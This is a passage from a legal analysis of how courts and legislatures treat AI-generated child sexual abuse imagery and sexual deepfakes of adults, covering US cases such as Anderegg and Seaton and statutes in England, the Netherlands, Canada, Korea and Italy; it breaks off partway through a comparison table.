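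In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the government could not defend the clause as an obscenity law, because Congress had not required an image to offend community standards or to lack serious value. The government relied instead on *Ferber*, but the Court held that *Ferber* did not support the clause. In *Ferber*, the Court had distinguished CSAM from other sexual material because children are exploited in producing it, and no children are exploited in producing virtual CSAM. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the Act banned "the visual depiction of an idea", that of teenagers having sex, which is an old theme in art and literature.

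The government's remaining argument was that the images might cause harm indirectly. It said they could help abusers groom children, encourage people to commit abuse, sustain the market for real material, and make real pictures harder to identify. The Court rejected these arguments and struck the clause down as overbroad. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can invalidate a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech, even if Congress could have banned some of the same material with a narrower law.

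Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *High court strikes down 'virtual' child porn ban*, they thought the Court did not have to read the Act as covering serious art and could have limited it to computer images "virtually indistinguishable" from real children. That reading would have excluded films with young-looking adults, but it would not have answered the majority's other objection, that no child had been harmed.

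### Congress turns to obscenity

Congress responded in April 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which made two changes. One amended the definition of child pornography again, replacing "appears to be" with language covering computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a minor. It also gave defendants a defence if they could prove that nobody had used an actual minor to produce the image. A user who still has his prompts and the model's settings might prove this fairly easily, but someone who got the same image from a stranger would struggle to do so.

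The other change was a new offence, set out in the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers a visual depiction "of any kind", including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting, that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The depiction must also be obscene, which the 1996 Act did not require. The prosecution does not have to prove that the minor exists.

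Producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, or possessing it with intent to distribute it, carries a sentence of five to twenty years in prison. Simple possession has no minimum sentence, and the maximum is generally ten years. A narrow defence to possession covers a person who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The defence would help somebody who received one such image from a website, but it is less useful to users of generative models, because image generators often return several pictures for each request.

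Congress also kept part of its old approach. An alternative version of each form of the offense covers certain graphic images that show, or appear to show, a minor and lack serious value, without requiring the other two parts of the *Miller* test. In 2008 a federal judge in Iowa held that version unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley*, a case against a collector of Japanese comics, because it could punish material that is not obscene. Prosecutors face less constitutional risk with the version that requires obscenity, which they used against Anderegg.

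This limit has given obscenity law a new use. In *The Myth Revisited*, Kinsley (2026) examined obscenity prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal cases against producers of adult pornography had almost disappeared. Prosecutors now bring federal obscenity charges mainly alongside child pornography charges. Obscenity should not be hard to prove for a photorealistic sexual image of a small child, because community standards hardly differ on the subject and a single generated picture rarely has a surrounding story that could give it serious value.

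### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the CyberTipline, the national American reporting service for child sexual exploitation. The user had sent a direct message containing what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. He had explained in the same conversation that he made the images by typing text prompts into Stable Diffusion, a generative model that people can run on their own computers. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he used his laptop to generate hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children.

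A grand jury charged him with four offences:

1. producing obscene depictions of minors engaged in sexually explicit conduct;
2. distributing them;
3. transferring such material to a minor under sixteen;
4. possessing at least one of them.

The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession count under *Stanley* but let the other counts proceed. The government appealed before any trial, so the appeals court assumed that the allegations were true. At the hearing, the government conceded that the images do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one. It therefore could not rely on *Ferber* or *Osborne*, which are both based on harm to the child in the picture. It needed another argument for why *Stanley* did not protect possession of the images.

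#### Two attempts to get around *Stanley*

The government argued that the case involved more than private possession, because the federal offence requires a link with interstate commerce. Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded the model from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's reels of film had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Such a link mostly serves to give Congress the power to legislate and has little to do with why the conduct is wrong. The government had also admitted that, on the possession count, it would rely only on Anderegg having the images at home.

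The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court had remarked that the government may not criminalise the mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". The Seventh Circuit read the remark as contrasting obscenity with CSAM, and pointed out that *Stanley* had depended on where the films were, not on what they showed. This seems the fairer reading of *Stanley*, but the 1969 case did not require the Court to consider children, so the Supreme Court could still adopt the government's limit without contradicting itself.

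*Stanley* allowed for exceptions where there are compelling reasons to override the right. The government offered four such reasons, all of which the Supreme Court had heard before.

#### The government's four reasons

The government argued that offenders may use obscene virtual CSAM to groom children. The judges accepted that abusers do use obscene images this way, and that realistic pictures may be more dangerous than the cartoons discussed in 2002. But the Supreme Court had held that the government cannot ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite future time, or ban what adults may see because children might come across it. The argument is also a little weaker in this case because Anderegg allegedly sent such images to a minor, and the government can punish him for that under the remaining counts.

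The government argued that engaging with these images may normalise sexual activity with children and so put real children at risk. In 2002 the Supreme Court had asked for "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, which left the government free to return with better evidence. The Seventh Circuit compared the government's new brief with its old one and found that it only repeated the earlier argument.

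In a footnote to the opinion, reproduced in full as LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But the Commission had reported in 2012 that, according to most research, viewing such material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences. A 2009 psychological study did not establish whether fantasies lead to acts, acts lead to fantasies, or something else, such as sex drive, produces both. The 43.9 per cent figure covers only people who were convicted, and it cannot show what would have happened if they had never seen the pictures. None of these findings, as the court reported them, isolated the effect of virtual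 images.

The government argued that a ban on possessing virtual CSAM would reduce trade in real CSAM. The Supreme Court had called this "somewhat implausible" in 2002, because if the two were interchangeable, few people would risk prison by abusing real children when they could sell fakes. The Seventh Circuit applied the same reasoning. That reasoning is not very strong, because it assumes that people make CSAM mainly for money and that buyers do not care whether the child is real. Some offenders abuse children for their own gratification and record it, and the availability of fakes would not deter them. But this does not help the government, because a ban on fakes would not stop offenders who do not respond to the market.

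Finally, the government argued that it was becoming harder to prove that an image shows an actual child. People with real CSAM might escape conviction by claiming that a computer made it, and investigators might waste time searching for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech, and that protected speech does not become unprotected "merely because it resembles the latter". The same worry about proof probably explains the British law of 1994.

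This argument has strengthened more than the others over time. In 2002 the difficulty of telling generated images from real ones was largely a prediction, but by 2026 the Seventh Circuit could describe the two as virtually indistinguishable. However, the 2003 Act already makes a defendant prove that nobody used an actual child, which shifts part of the difficulty of proof to the defendant if the rule works. And police would still have to search for children who turn out not to exist even if possessing the fakes were a crime.

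#### The judges' misgivings

The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about the result but said they had to follow Supreme Court precedent, which does not lapse because technology has changed. In *McBoyle*, Holmes left it to Congress to cover stolen aeroplanes, but here Congress had already written a statute that plainly covered Anderegg's conduct. The obstacle was the Constitution, so redrafting the possession offence is unlikely to help, and a change would have to come from the Supreme Court.

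Judge John Lee, who wrote the three-judge panel's opinion, added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. Judge Joshua Kolar joined it. Lee recalled that Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas had foreseen the problem in 2002. Thomas had written that if technology came to thwart prosecutions for real CSAM, the government might well have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful speech. Lee cited reports that generated images now burden investigators who handle CyberTipline tips, and that offenders may disguise real pictures as computer-made ones.

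Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If the makers of virtual CSAM want real material to train their models on, a market for virtual images could increase demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. This is a better market argument than the one from 2002 because it does not treat real and fake pictures as substitutes, but it needs evidence. A developer who collects pictures in bulk from the web and picks up some illegal ones does not create demand for abuse. Somebody who seeks out CSAM to adapt a model comes much closer to doing so, but the government would have to show that this happens often enough to matter. Lee accepted that the record in Anderegg's case was too thin to settle the point.

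#### The counts that remain

Anderegg still faces trial for production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The production count matters most to other users, because they may never send a picture to anybody. *Stanley* concerned a man who only possessed films, and later cases refused to extend it to buying or transporting them. None of the cases the Seventh Circuit reviewed involved a person who made an obscene picture at home and kept it there. A defendant could argue that a right to possess the picture means little if the government can imprison him for at least five years for making it. The government could reply that the right in *Stanley* has always been compatible with punishing everybody who supplied the films. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide this, because only the possession count was before it. If a jury convicts Anderegg of production, he can raise the argument on appeal.

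The blog post Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicted that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. WBAP, a Texas radio station, suggested in *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) that the ruling might lead to a constitutional test of Texas law. At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Lyons (2026) argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM on today's scale, and that its reasons at least deserve reconsideration. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law on obscenity and child pornography.

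The Supreme Court could rule for the government without overruling its 2002 decision by holding that *Stanley* never covered obscene pictures of children. Non-obscene images would then remain as protected as they are now. News outlets and legal commentators do not appear to have reported a rehearing, a petition to the Supreme Court or a trial by early December 2026. The government's usual 90 days to file a petition would have ended on 23 November, but the Court can extend the deadline. For now the ruling binds federal courts in only three states.

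### Receiving obscene drawings

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states, considered a related question in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), ten months before *Anderegg*. Officers had found three anime pictures of sexual acts between young boys and a woman on Seaton's computer, along with many deleted CSAM images. A jury convicted him of receiving obscene depictions of minors and of possessing child pornography, a combination of charges that Kinsley describes as typical.

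Seaton argued that the government could not punish him for receiving the anime pictures because they showed no real children. The judges rejected this argument because the 2003 offence requires obscenity, and the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. The 1996 Act had failed because it lacked that requirement. The judges also held that a reasonable jury could find the pictures obscene and different from the books and films Seaton had cited.

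The result is compatible with *Anderegg*, since Seaton was convicted of receiving the pictures and *Stanley* gives no right to receive obscene material from others. But the judges' broad statement about obscene images does not settle whether possession at home can be punished, and their opinion does not mention *Stanley*. They cited *United States v. Buie* (2019), where the same court upheld the possession offence against a facial challenge, meaning a claim that the offence is invalid in general. Anderegg claimed only that it was invalid as applied to him, so a defendant in Arkansas could still try his argument.

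Under these cases, how a person obtained an image matters more than the image itself. A man in Arkansas who downloads three drawings risks at least five years in prison. The government cannot convict a man in Wisconsin for having hundreds of photorealistic images at home, though it can still charge him with making or receiving them. Prosecutors will presumably drop the possession charge and look for evidence of how he obtained the files.

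### Altered pictures of real children

The law is much stricter when a generated or altered picture shows a child who exists. The 1996 Act also banned morphed images, meaning pictures "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexual conduct. The plaintiffs in the 2002 case did not challenge this ban, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*, and it is still in force. The Supreme Court remarked in passing that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the films in *Ferber*.

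Under this rule the prosecution does not have to prove obscenity. A minor is identifiable if people could recognise her as an actual person from her face, likeness or some other distinguishing feature, and the prosecution need not establish her name. Defendants cannot raise the defence that nobody used an actual minor. The word "created" makes the American definition better suited to generative models than the English one, which depends on whether an image is "derived" from a photograph. American prosecutors of a man like Hugh Nelson would have to show that the finished picture was recognisably a particular child, without having to find the holiday photo he started from.

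In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of a man who had put real girls' faces on the bodies of adult women in sexual pictures. He argued that the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply because no child had taken part in a sexual act. The judges answered that the girls were recognisable and that the pictures put their reputations and emotional well-being at risk. *Ferber* was mainly about what an adult had done to a child in order to film it, but the harm in *Hotaling* came from attaching a child's identity to something that never happened to her.

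The Eighth Circuit recognized this difference in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). Anderson had put his young half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. Because the people having sex were adults, the court held that the picture fell outside *Ferber*'s category of unprotected speech. It then applied strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction on speech to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn to serve it. The court upheld the conviction, finding that the government had a compelling interest in protecting children from being shown in this way and that the law went no further than necessary.

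In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a technician had found sexual pictures on a man's computer with his grandchildren's faces added to them. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi followed *Hotaling* and held that the First Amendment does not protect morphed images of real children. It declined to apply strict scrutiny, as the Eighth Circuit had. The choice of approach did not affect the guilt of the defendant in either circuit's case, but it could matter for a picture that nobody else has seen. If these images are unprotected, the government does not have to justify the ban separately for private possession. Under strict scrutiny it does, and harm is harder to show when the child does not know the picture exists.

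*State v. Zidel* (2008) concerned a summer camp photographer who had put the faces of girls from the camp on the bodies of adults in sexual pictures. The state charged him only with possession. New Hampshire's highest court held that the First Amendment protected him, because no part of the pictures came from the abuse of a child and merely keeping them caused the girls no demonstrable harm.

The court in *Zidel* followed the Supreme Court's reasoning closely, looking for someone who had been hurt and finding nobody. The weakness of the decision is its assumption that private pictures stay private. Zidel's came to light because they were on discs he had handed to the camp, and Mecham's because a technician looked at his computer. Whether other people see a girl's face in such a file depends on the care and goodwill of the man who made it. The federal appeals decisions seem more convincing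 on that point, and *Zidel* does not prevent federal prosecutors from charging somebody in New Hampshire under federal law. According to a report by the North Dakota Legislature, courts have consistently read federal law to cover sexual images of identifiable minors, "even if altered".

Most new cases of this kind will involve generated pictures. Stoddard (2026), in *Colorado man convicted of using AI, dark web*, reported in December that a man had been found guilty on six counts, after evidence that he had obtained CSAM from the dark web and generated obscene pictures of a child he knew. Such pictures can fall under both the rule on morphed images and the 2003 obscenity offence. A harder case is a generated face that happens to resemble a real child the user has never seen. People might well recognise her, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he knowingly made or kept a picture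 of her, because he did not know she existed. If the image is obscene, prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging him under the 2003 Act.

### What can be prosecuted

Federal prosecutors therefore have to work out whom the picture shows, whether it is obscene, and what the defendant did with it. Their task is easier if the defendant offered the material to others as real CSAM. That is an offence even if the picture is generated, because the crime lies in the offer, and the Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Williams* (2008). The Take It Down Act, a separate law Congress passed in 2025, covers the online publication of intimate fakes more generally, including those of adults.

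The table shows the federal position at the end of 2026, except where it mentions a state.

| What the image shows | Making | Sending to others | Receiving | Possessing at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of a real child | Crime | Crime (*Ferber*) | Crime | Crime (*Osborne*) |
| A real, identifiable child, in a morphed or generated image | Crime | Crime (*Anderson*) | Crime | Crime (*Hotaling*, *Mecham*); protected under New Hampshire's *Zidel* |
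| An invented child, obscene | Crime under the 2003 Act; constitutional challenge still possible if the image never leaves the home | Crime | Crime (*Seaton*) | Protected in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin (*Anderegg*); open to the same challenge elsewhere |
| An invented child, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected, unless offered as real CSAM (*Williams*) | Protected | Protected |

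## Sexual deepfakes of adults: consent and the altered image

In the American cases on morphed images, prosecutors had the advantage of an existing ban on sexual pictures of children, and courts asked whether it covered altered ones. Pornography showing adults is generally lawful, so courts have no similar ban to start from when a woman objects that someone put her face into a pornographic film without her consent.

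Many countries already had offences based on a lack of consent, such as secret filming and "revenge porn", the publication of intimate pictures without the agreement of the person in them. In several countries, these offences did not cover sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated sexual images of real people, even though they seemed the obvious ones to apply.

### A recording of something that happened

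The English voyeurism offence of 2003 punishes a person who, for sexual gratification, records someone doing a private act such as undressing, knowing that she does not consent. The maker of a deepfake usually starts with a picture of a fully clothed woman, which she may have posted herself. In that case he has not recorded her doing a private act, and the body in the finished image is another person's or computer-generated.

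The English revenge porn offence had the same foundation. Section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, in force from 13 April 2015, made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the subject's consent and with the intention of causing them distress. The maximum sentence was two years. Section 35 excluded pictures that were private or sexual only because they had been altered, and pictures in which only the alteration connected the victim with the sexual content. A man could therefore commit the offence by disclosing a cropped version of a real intimate photograph of his former wife, but not by disclosing a picture of her face on a performer's body, however convincing it was.

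The exclusion makes sense if the offence protects secrets, since a fake does not reveal any. But the victim's colleagues may not know that the image is fake, and she has to persuade each of them. In 2016 the Scottish Parliament instead created an offence that covers photographs "whether or not the image has been altered in any way", provided that somebody originally captured the image by photography. A face swap falls within those words, but a picture generated entirely by a model may not.

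### Borrowed offences

Prosecutors therefore looked for other crimes to charge. In 2018 a London court jailed Davide Buccheri, a former intern at a finance company, for 16 weeks after he put a colleague's face into pornographic pictures and posted them online. He was convicted of harassment, which requires a course of conduct, so a single upload might not have been enough.

Tokyo police arrested two men in October 2020 on suspicion of putting celebrities' faces into pornographic films and publishing them. Japan had no offence specific to deepfakes, and the police relied on defamation and copyright. The victims of the copyright offence were the companies that had made the source films and owned the rights. Defamation concerns the woman whose face is used, but Japanese law defines it as damaging a person's reputation by publicly alleging facts. It is hard to identify any alleged fact when a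 website openly advertises its videos as face swaps.

Goudsmit Samaritter, Aksay and Oerlemans (2023), in *Strafbaarstelling van seksuele deepfakes*, describe a 2019 Dutch appeal judgment against a man who had put his former partner's head on naked bodies and spread the pictures online. The court convicted him of defamation, which applies whether or not the pictures are genuine. But defamation requires publicity, and uploading a video without a name or other text may not be enough. Goudsmit Samaritter (2024), in *Deepfake pornografie*, also objects that a defamation conviction treats appearing in a sexual picture as a disgrace, because Dutch defamation traditionally means accusing somebody of something immoral or illegal.

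Taiwanese prosecutors used data protection law against Chu Yu-chen, a YouTuber who had sold sexual deepfakes of more than a hundred women, including politicians and entertainers. In 2022 a court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison for misusing personal data. Unlike defamation, this charge does not depend on anyone believing the video, because a face is personal data either way. But it treats the offence much like a shop's sale of its customers' telephone numbers. Taiwan's legislature evidently found this inadequate, and in 2023 it added an offence of fabricating sexual images of a person to the Criminal Code, with a maximum sentence of five years, or seven if done for profit.

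These prosecutions put little strain on the principle of legality, because harassment, copyright infringement and misuse of data had all happened in the ordinary sense of the words. But the convictions were for something other than what the women complained of, and they depended on details such as a caption or a second upload.

### The Amsterdam judgment

The clearest example of a court applying an intimate-image offence to a deepfake comes from the Netherlands. Since 2020, article 139h of the Dutch Criminal Code has punished anyone who unlawfully makes a sexual image (*afbeelding*) of a person, or who publishes such an image knowing that this may be to the person's disadvantage. Parliament aimed the article at revenge porn, and neither the text nor the explanatory documents mention deepfakes.

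Welmoed Sijtsma, a television presenter and journalist, discovered that someone had put her face into an existing pornographic video. She made a documentary about it in 2022 and reported it to the police, who found a suspect. On 2 November 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that article 139h covers a deepfake if a right-thinking person could not, at first sight, distinguish it from a real image, so the decisive question was whom the image appears to show.

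Goudsmit Samaritter points out that the judges could instead have defined an image as a snapshot of reality, which would have made it harder to apply the article to deepfakes. She defends their choice by comparing photographs with paintings. Viewers can see that a painting is a painter's version of the sitter, which protects the sitter, but a photograph makes them forget the photographer. A person who has seen an acquaintance on television says "I saw you", not "I saw a picture of you". Viewers treat a convincing fake the same way, and the woman in it cannot plausibly say that it isn't her.

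The wording solidly supports the judgment. An *afbeelding* is a depiction, and the word does not imply a camera. The plain words would even cover a painted nude, so the court's realism test makes the offence narrower than its text. The article's purpose also points towards conviction, since the government justified it by saying that people should decide for themselves whether anybody makes intimate images of them.

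It is less certain that the defendant could have foreseen the result. The prosecution could point to a March 2021 case in which a court in The Hague convicted a man after police found sexual deepfakes of a colleague and an acquaintance on his phone. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government cited that conviction and said that article 139h covers making such images without consent. Those answers probably came too late to warn whoever made the Sijtsma video, and police were still advising victims to report defamation. In the defendant's favour, all the examples in the legislative history involve somebody with a camera. A 2021 Tilburg University study also argued that "making" an image under article 139h should not include making a deepfake, although it found the existing law generally sufficient, as Hugenholtz (2026) recalls.

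Even so, the judgment probably satisfies the European test. That test allows for legal advice, and a lawyer who had read the 2021 ruling would have warned a client of a serious risk. The argument is even stronger for publishing deepfakes, because the Tilburg objection concerned only making them. The ruling did not alter settled case law, and no court had told makers of deepfakes that they were safe. However, it is a first-instance decision, so other Dutch courts can depart from it.

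### Two Canadian acquittals

Canadian judges reached the opposite result on an offence with much the same purpose. Section 162.1 of the Criminal Code, in force since 2015, makes it a crime to distribute an intimate image without the consent of the person it shows. Until July 2026, the section defined such an image as "a visual recording of a person made by any means" in which the person is nude, exposing "his or her" intimate parts or engaged in sexual activity.

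In the earlier case, a man in Burlington, Ontario, was accused of sending pictures of his wife to a stranger over Snapchat. In one she wore a bra, which was not enough nudity for the offence. In the other, somebody had put her head on another woman's naked body. CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit* (2025) reports that Justice Brian Puddington called such conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene" but held that it was not the offence charged, because the picture did not show the wife's own body. He thought Parliament would not have written "the person" and "his or her" if it had meant to include fakes.

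#### The Halifax case

The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia examined the question much more thoroughly in *R v MSK* (2026). The defendant had found social media pictures of women he knew from high school, used AI software to make them appear naked, and sent the results to some of the women and to other people. He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture. Both sides agreed on the facts, and the only issue left for trial was whether the images were "intimate images".

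The prosecution had good arguments. In 2021 Ontario's Court of Appeal had held that a FaceTime call was a visual recording even though it could not be replayed, because the section should keep up with technology. The words "by any means" are broad. A government working group, reporting in 2013 before the offence existed, worried that altered images could give defendants an easy defence and recommended that the offence not require an unaltered image. The prosecutor also asked how much retouching it would take to turn a real nude into a fake one, and whether editing a fingernail would be enough.

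Academics had disagreed on whether the section covered altered images. Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, thought that on a plain reading it covered only authentic images. Robert Diab, of Thompson Rivers University, agreed but argued that courts may depart from the plain reading where it would produce arbitrary results. Under that reading, a man could escape liability by altering a real nude photo of his partner before posting it.

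Judge Bronwyn Duffy agreed with the prosecution about privacy. She found that a woman who posts an ordinary picture of herself can reasonably expect that nobody will turn it into a nude, and that the images violated the women's dignity and sexual integrity. She still acquitted the defendant of this charge, because the images were not visual recordings. Canada's child pornography offence uses the wider term "visual representation", which lawyers generally agree covers deepfakes. Parliament was already considering a bill to bring AI images within section 162.1, and she asked why it would do so if the section already covered them. She also relied on fair notice, and said that courts may adapt a statute to gradual change but that generative AI was a much larger change. A conviction would "force-feed it into incompatible legislation", a phrase close to the "Procrustean attempt" that English judges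 had condemned in the Prestel case.

The argument from the pending bill is the weakest part of Judge Duffy's reasoning. Legislatures often amend a statute to remove doubt, and Canada's Interpretation Act says that an amendment does not by itself imply that the law was different before. The wording is a better ground, because the definition refers to privacy "at the time of the recording", which suggests an event that somebody recorded. FaceTime fits that easily because a real person is in front of the lens. Judge Duffy also did not need to find that the word was clear, because a Canadian court that finds two plausible readings of an offence must choose the one that favours the accused.

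The Dutch and Canadian courts reached different results because their statutes were worded differently, not because they disagreed about deepfakes. The Dutch statute covered an "image" and the Canadian one a "recording", much as one nineteenth-century code protected a "thing" and another a "good". The Halifax defendant was still punished, because he had two other convictions on the same facts. The Ontario defendant was apparently less exposed to other charges, because he had sent the picture to one stranger and not to his wife.

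#### The new definition

Canada's Parliament responded quickly with Bill C-16, which became law on 18 June 2026 and mostly took effect on 18 July, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act*. Marck explains in *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes* that an intimate image can now be either a visual recording or a "visual representation" made by electronic or mechanical means, including AI. A representation must show an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity, and must be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". The maximum sentence rose from five years to ten, according to the Department's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16*.

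The National Association of Women and the Law, an advocacy group, criticised the test of whether a depiction is likely to be mistaken for a recording. Nobody would mistake a sexual picture of a woman in outer space for a recording, but it uses her face and body in the same way. The group wanted the test to be only whether the body looks convincing. Another difficulty is that the test may depend on context. If a forum labels all its pictures as AI-generated, a defendant can say that no visitor was likely to be mistaken. The words "the depiction is likely to be mistaken" can support a test based on the picture alone, and courts will probably prefer that reading, because otherwise a defendant could avoid liability by adding a label.

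The amendment does not cover conduct that predates it. In May 2026 Ottawa police announced charges against two men accused of using AI to turn women's social media pictures into violent and sexual images. South Asian Daily's *AI Deepfake Case Exposes Dozens Of Canadian Women To Online Sexual Exploitation* (2026) reports that one man faces 79 charges, including harassment, threats and publishing obscene material. The charges against the other include publishing intimate images without consent, and if that charge rests on generated images, he can cite both acquittals. None of the charges has been proved.

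### England changes the definition, then adds offences

The Online Safety Act 2023 repealed the 2015 offence and replaced it with four new ones in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which took effect in England and Wales on 31 January 2024. The basic offence is to share a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state, without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. It carries up to six months in prison. The maximum is two years if the offender shares the image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, or threatens to share one.

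"Photograph or film" now includes an image, made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way, that appears to be a photograph or film. This is essentially the "pseudo-photograph" that Parliament introduced for images of children in 1994 and took another three decades to extend to adults. The test is how the image looks, so a label saying "fake" should not help the defendant. In the Halifax case, the court noted that English judges had already applied the amendments to a man from Essex, who was jailed in April 2025 for sharing deepfakes.

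Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, only sharing sexual deepfakes was a crime. A man who generated sexual images of his colleagues and kept them committed no offence, nor did one who paid somebody else to make them. The Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult, or to request one, without the person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Proving a reasonable excuse is a defence. The request is an offence even if nobody produces the image, which avoids much of the argument over who "makes" an image when a user types a prompt and a server generates it.

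Ministers brought these offences into force on 6 February 2026, after an outcry in the preceding weeks over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to undress women in pictures on the social network X. The same episode led to a civil case in the Netherlands. Golunova (2026) reports in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the court ordered X and xAI on 26 March to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the country.

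The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, returned to images that record something real. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a summary by a London law firm, lists the main changes:

- taking or recording an intimate picture without consent, with more serious versions for an intention to cause distress and for sexual gratification;
- installing or adapting equipment in order to do so;
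- copying an intimate picture that the sender had made available only for a limited time, for instance by taking a screenshot;
- court orders requiring an offender to delete the images, with a further offence for disobeying.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools. Kingsley Napley gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act would take effect, but that cannot be right for all of it, because in August the official text still showed its offences on child abuse image-generators as not in force. The date for each offence has to come from the section that creates it or the regulations that bring it into force.

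English law now makes recording an intimate image and fabricating one separate offences. It treats a real picture and a convincing fake alike only when someone shares the image.

### The Take It Down Act

The United States had no federal crime of sharing intimate images until 19 May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The Act distinguishes authentic images from what it calls digital forgeries. To convict somebody of publishing a forgery of an adult, the prosecution must prove that:

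1. he knowingly used an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app, to publish it;
2. it is an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, created or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one;
3. she did not consent to the publication;
4. she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
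5. it is not a matter of public concern;
6. he intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors, with separate offences for threats. For an authentic image, prosecutors must also prove that it was made or obtained in circumstances where the person could reasonably expect privacy. Congress left out that requirement for forgeries, so prosecutors do not have to argue, as they did in Halifax, that a woman can reasonably expect privacy in a scene that never took place. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims may care more about removal than about a trial. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told CP24 that many of them "just want it quickly taken down".

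Congress included several elements of the offence to satisfy the First Amendment. The public-concern exception and the harm requirement keep the offence from reaching news and satire, and the indistinguishability requirement excludes cartoons. After *Free Speech Coalition*, Congress could hardly rely on the falsity or offensiveness of the images alone. A defendant can still argue that some forgeries are protected speech, but would have to explain what a convincing fake of a private woman contributes that an obvious parody would not.

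According to federal prosecutors, James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the new offence of publishing digital forgeries. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to that offence, to cyberstalking and to producing obscene representations of child sexual abuse. Much of the case rested on the older offences, because the ban on ex post facto laws limited the new one to what he had published after 19 May 2025. Prosecutors often bring early cases under a new offence against defendants they could have convicted anyway, so its difficult elements go untested.

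### South Korea and Italy

South Korea legislated earlier than most countries. In 2020 it criminalised editing or synthesising images, video or sound of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that may arouse sexual desire or shame. The offence required intent to distribute the result. In August 2024 journalists exposed large numbers of Telegram groups in which users, many of them schoolboys, exchanged deepfakes of classmates, teachers and relatives. Within weeks the National Assembly removed the intent requirement and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also made possessing, buying, storing or watching such material punishable by up to three years in prison.

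Police recorded 156 cases in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Only 297 of the 2024 cases came in the first seven months, so most of the increase followed the press reports. Of the 682 suspects police identified that year, 548 were teenagers, including 104 who were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. Police recorded 1,553 cases in the twelve months to October 2025. These figures count what victims reported and police pursued, so they cannot show whether the new penalties deterred anybody. The typical suspect, however, is a schoolboy, who probably was not weighing the maximum sentence of seven years.

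Italy took a more general approach in its AI law of September 2025, in force since 10 October that year. The law added article 612-quater to the Criminal Code, which punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by distributing, without consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that can deceive people about their genuineness. The sentence is one to five years. The content need not be sexual, so the article also covers a faked speech or a cloned voice. It does not cover an equally convincing montage made by hand, because the offence requires the use of AI.

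The table compares the positions at the end of 2026.

| | Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult | Making one and keeping it | How convincing it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Crime, up to 2 years | Crime since 6 February 2026 | Appears to be a photograph or film |
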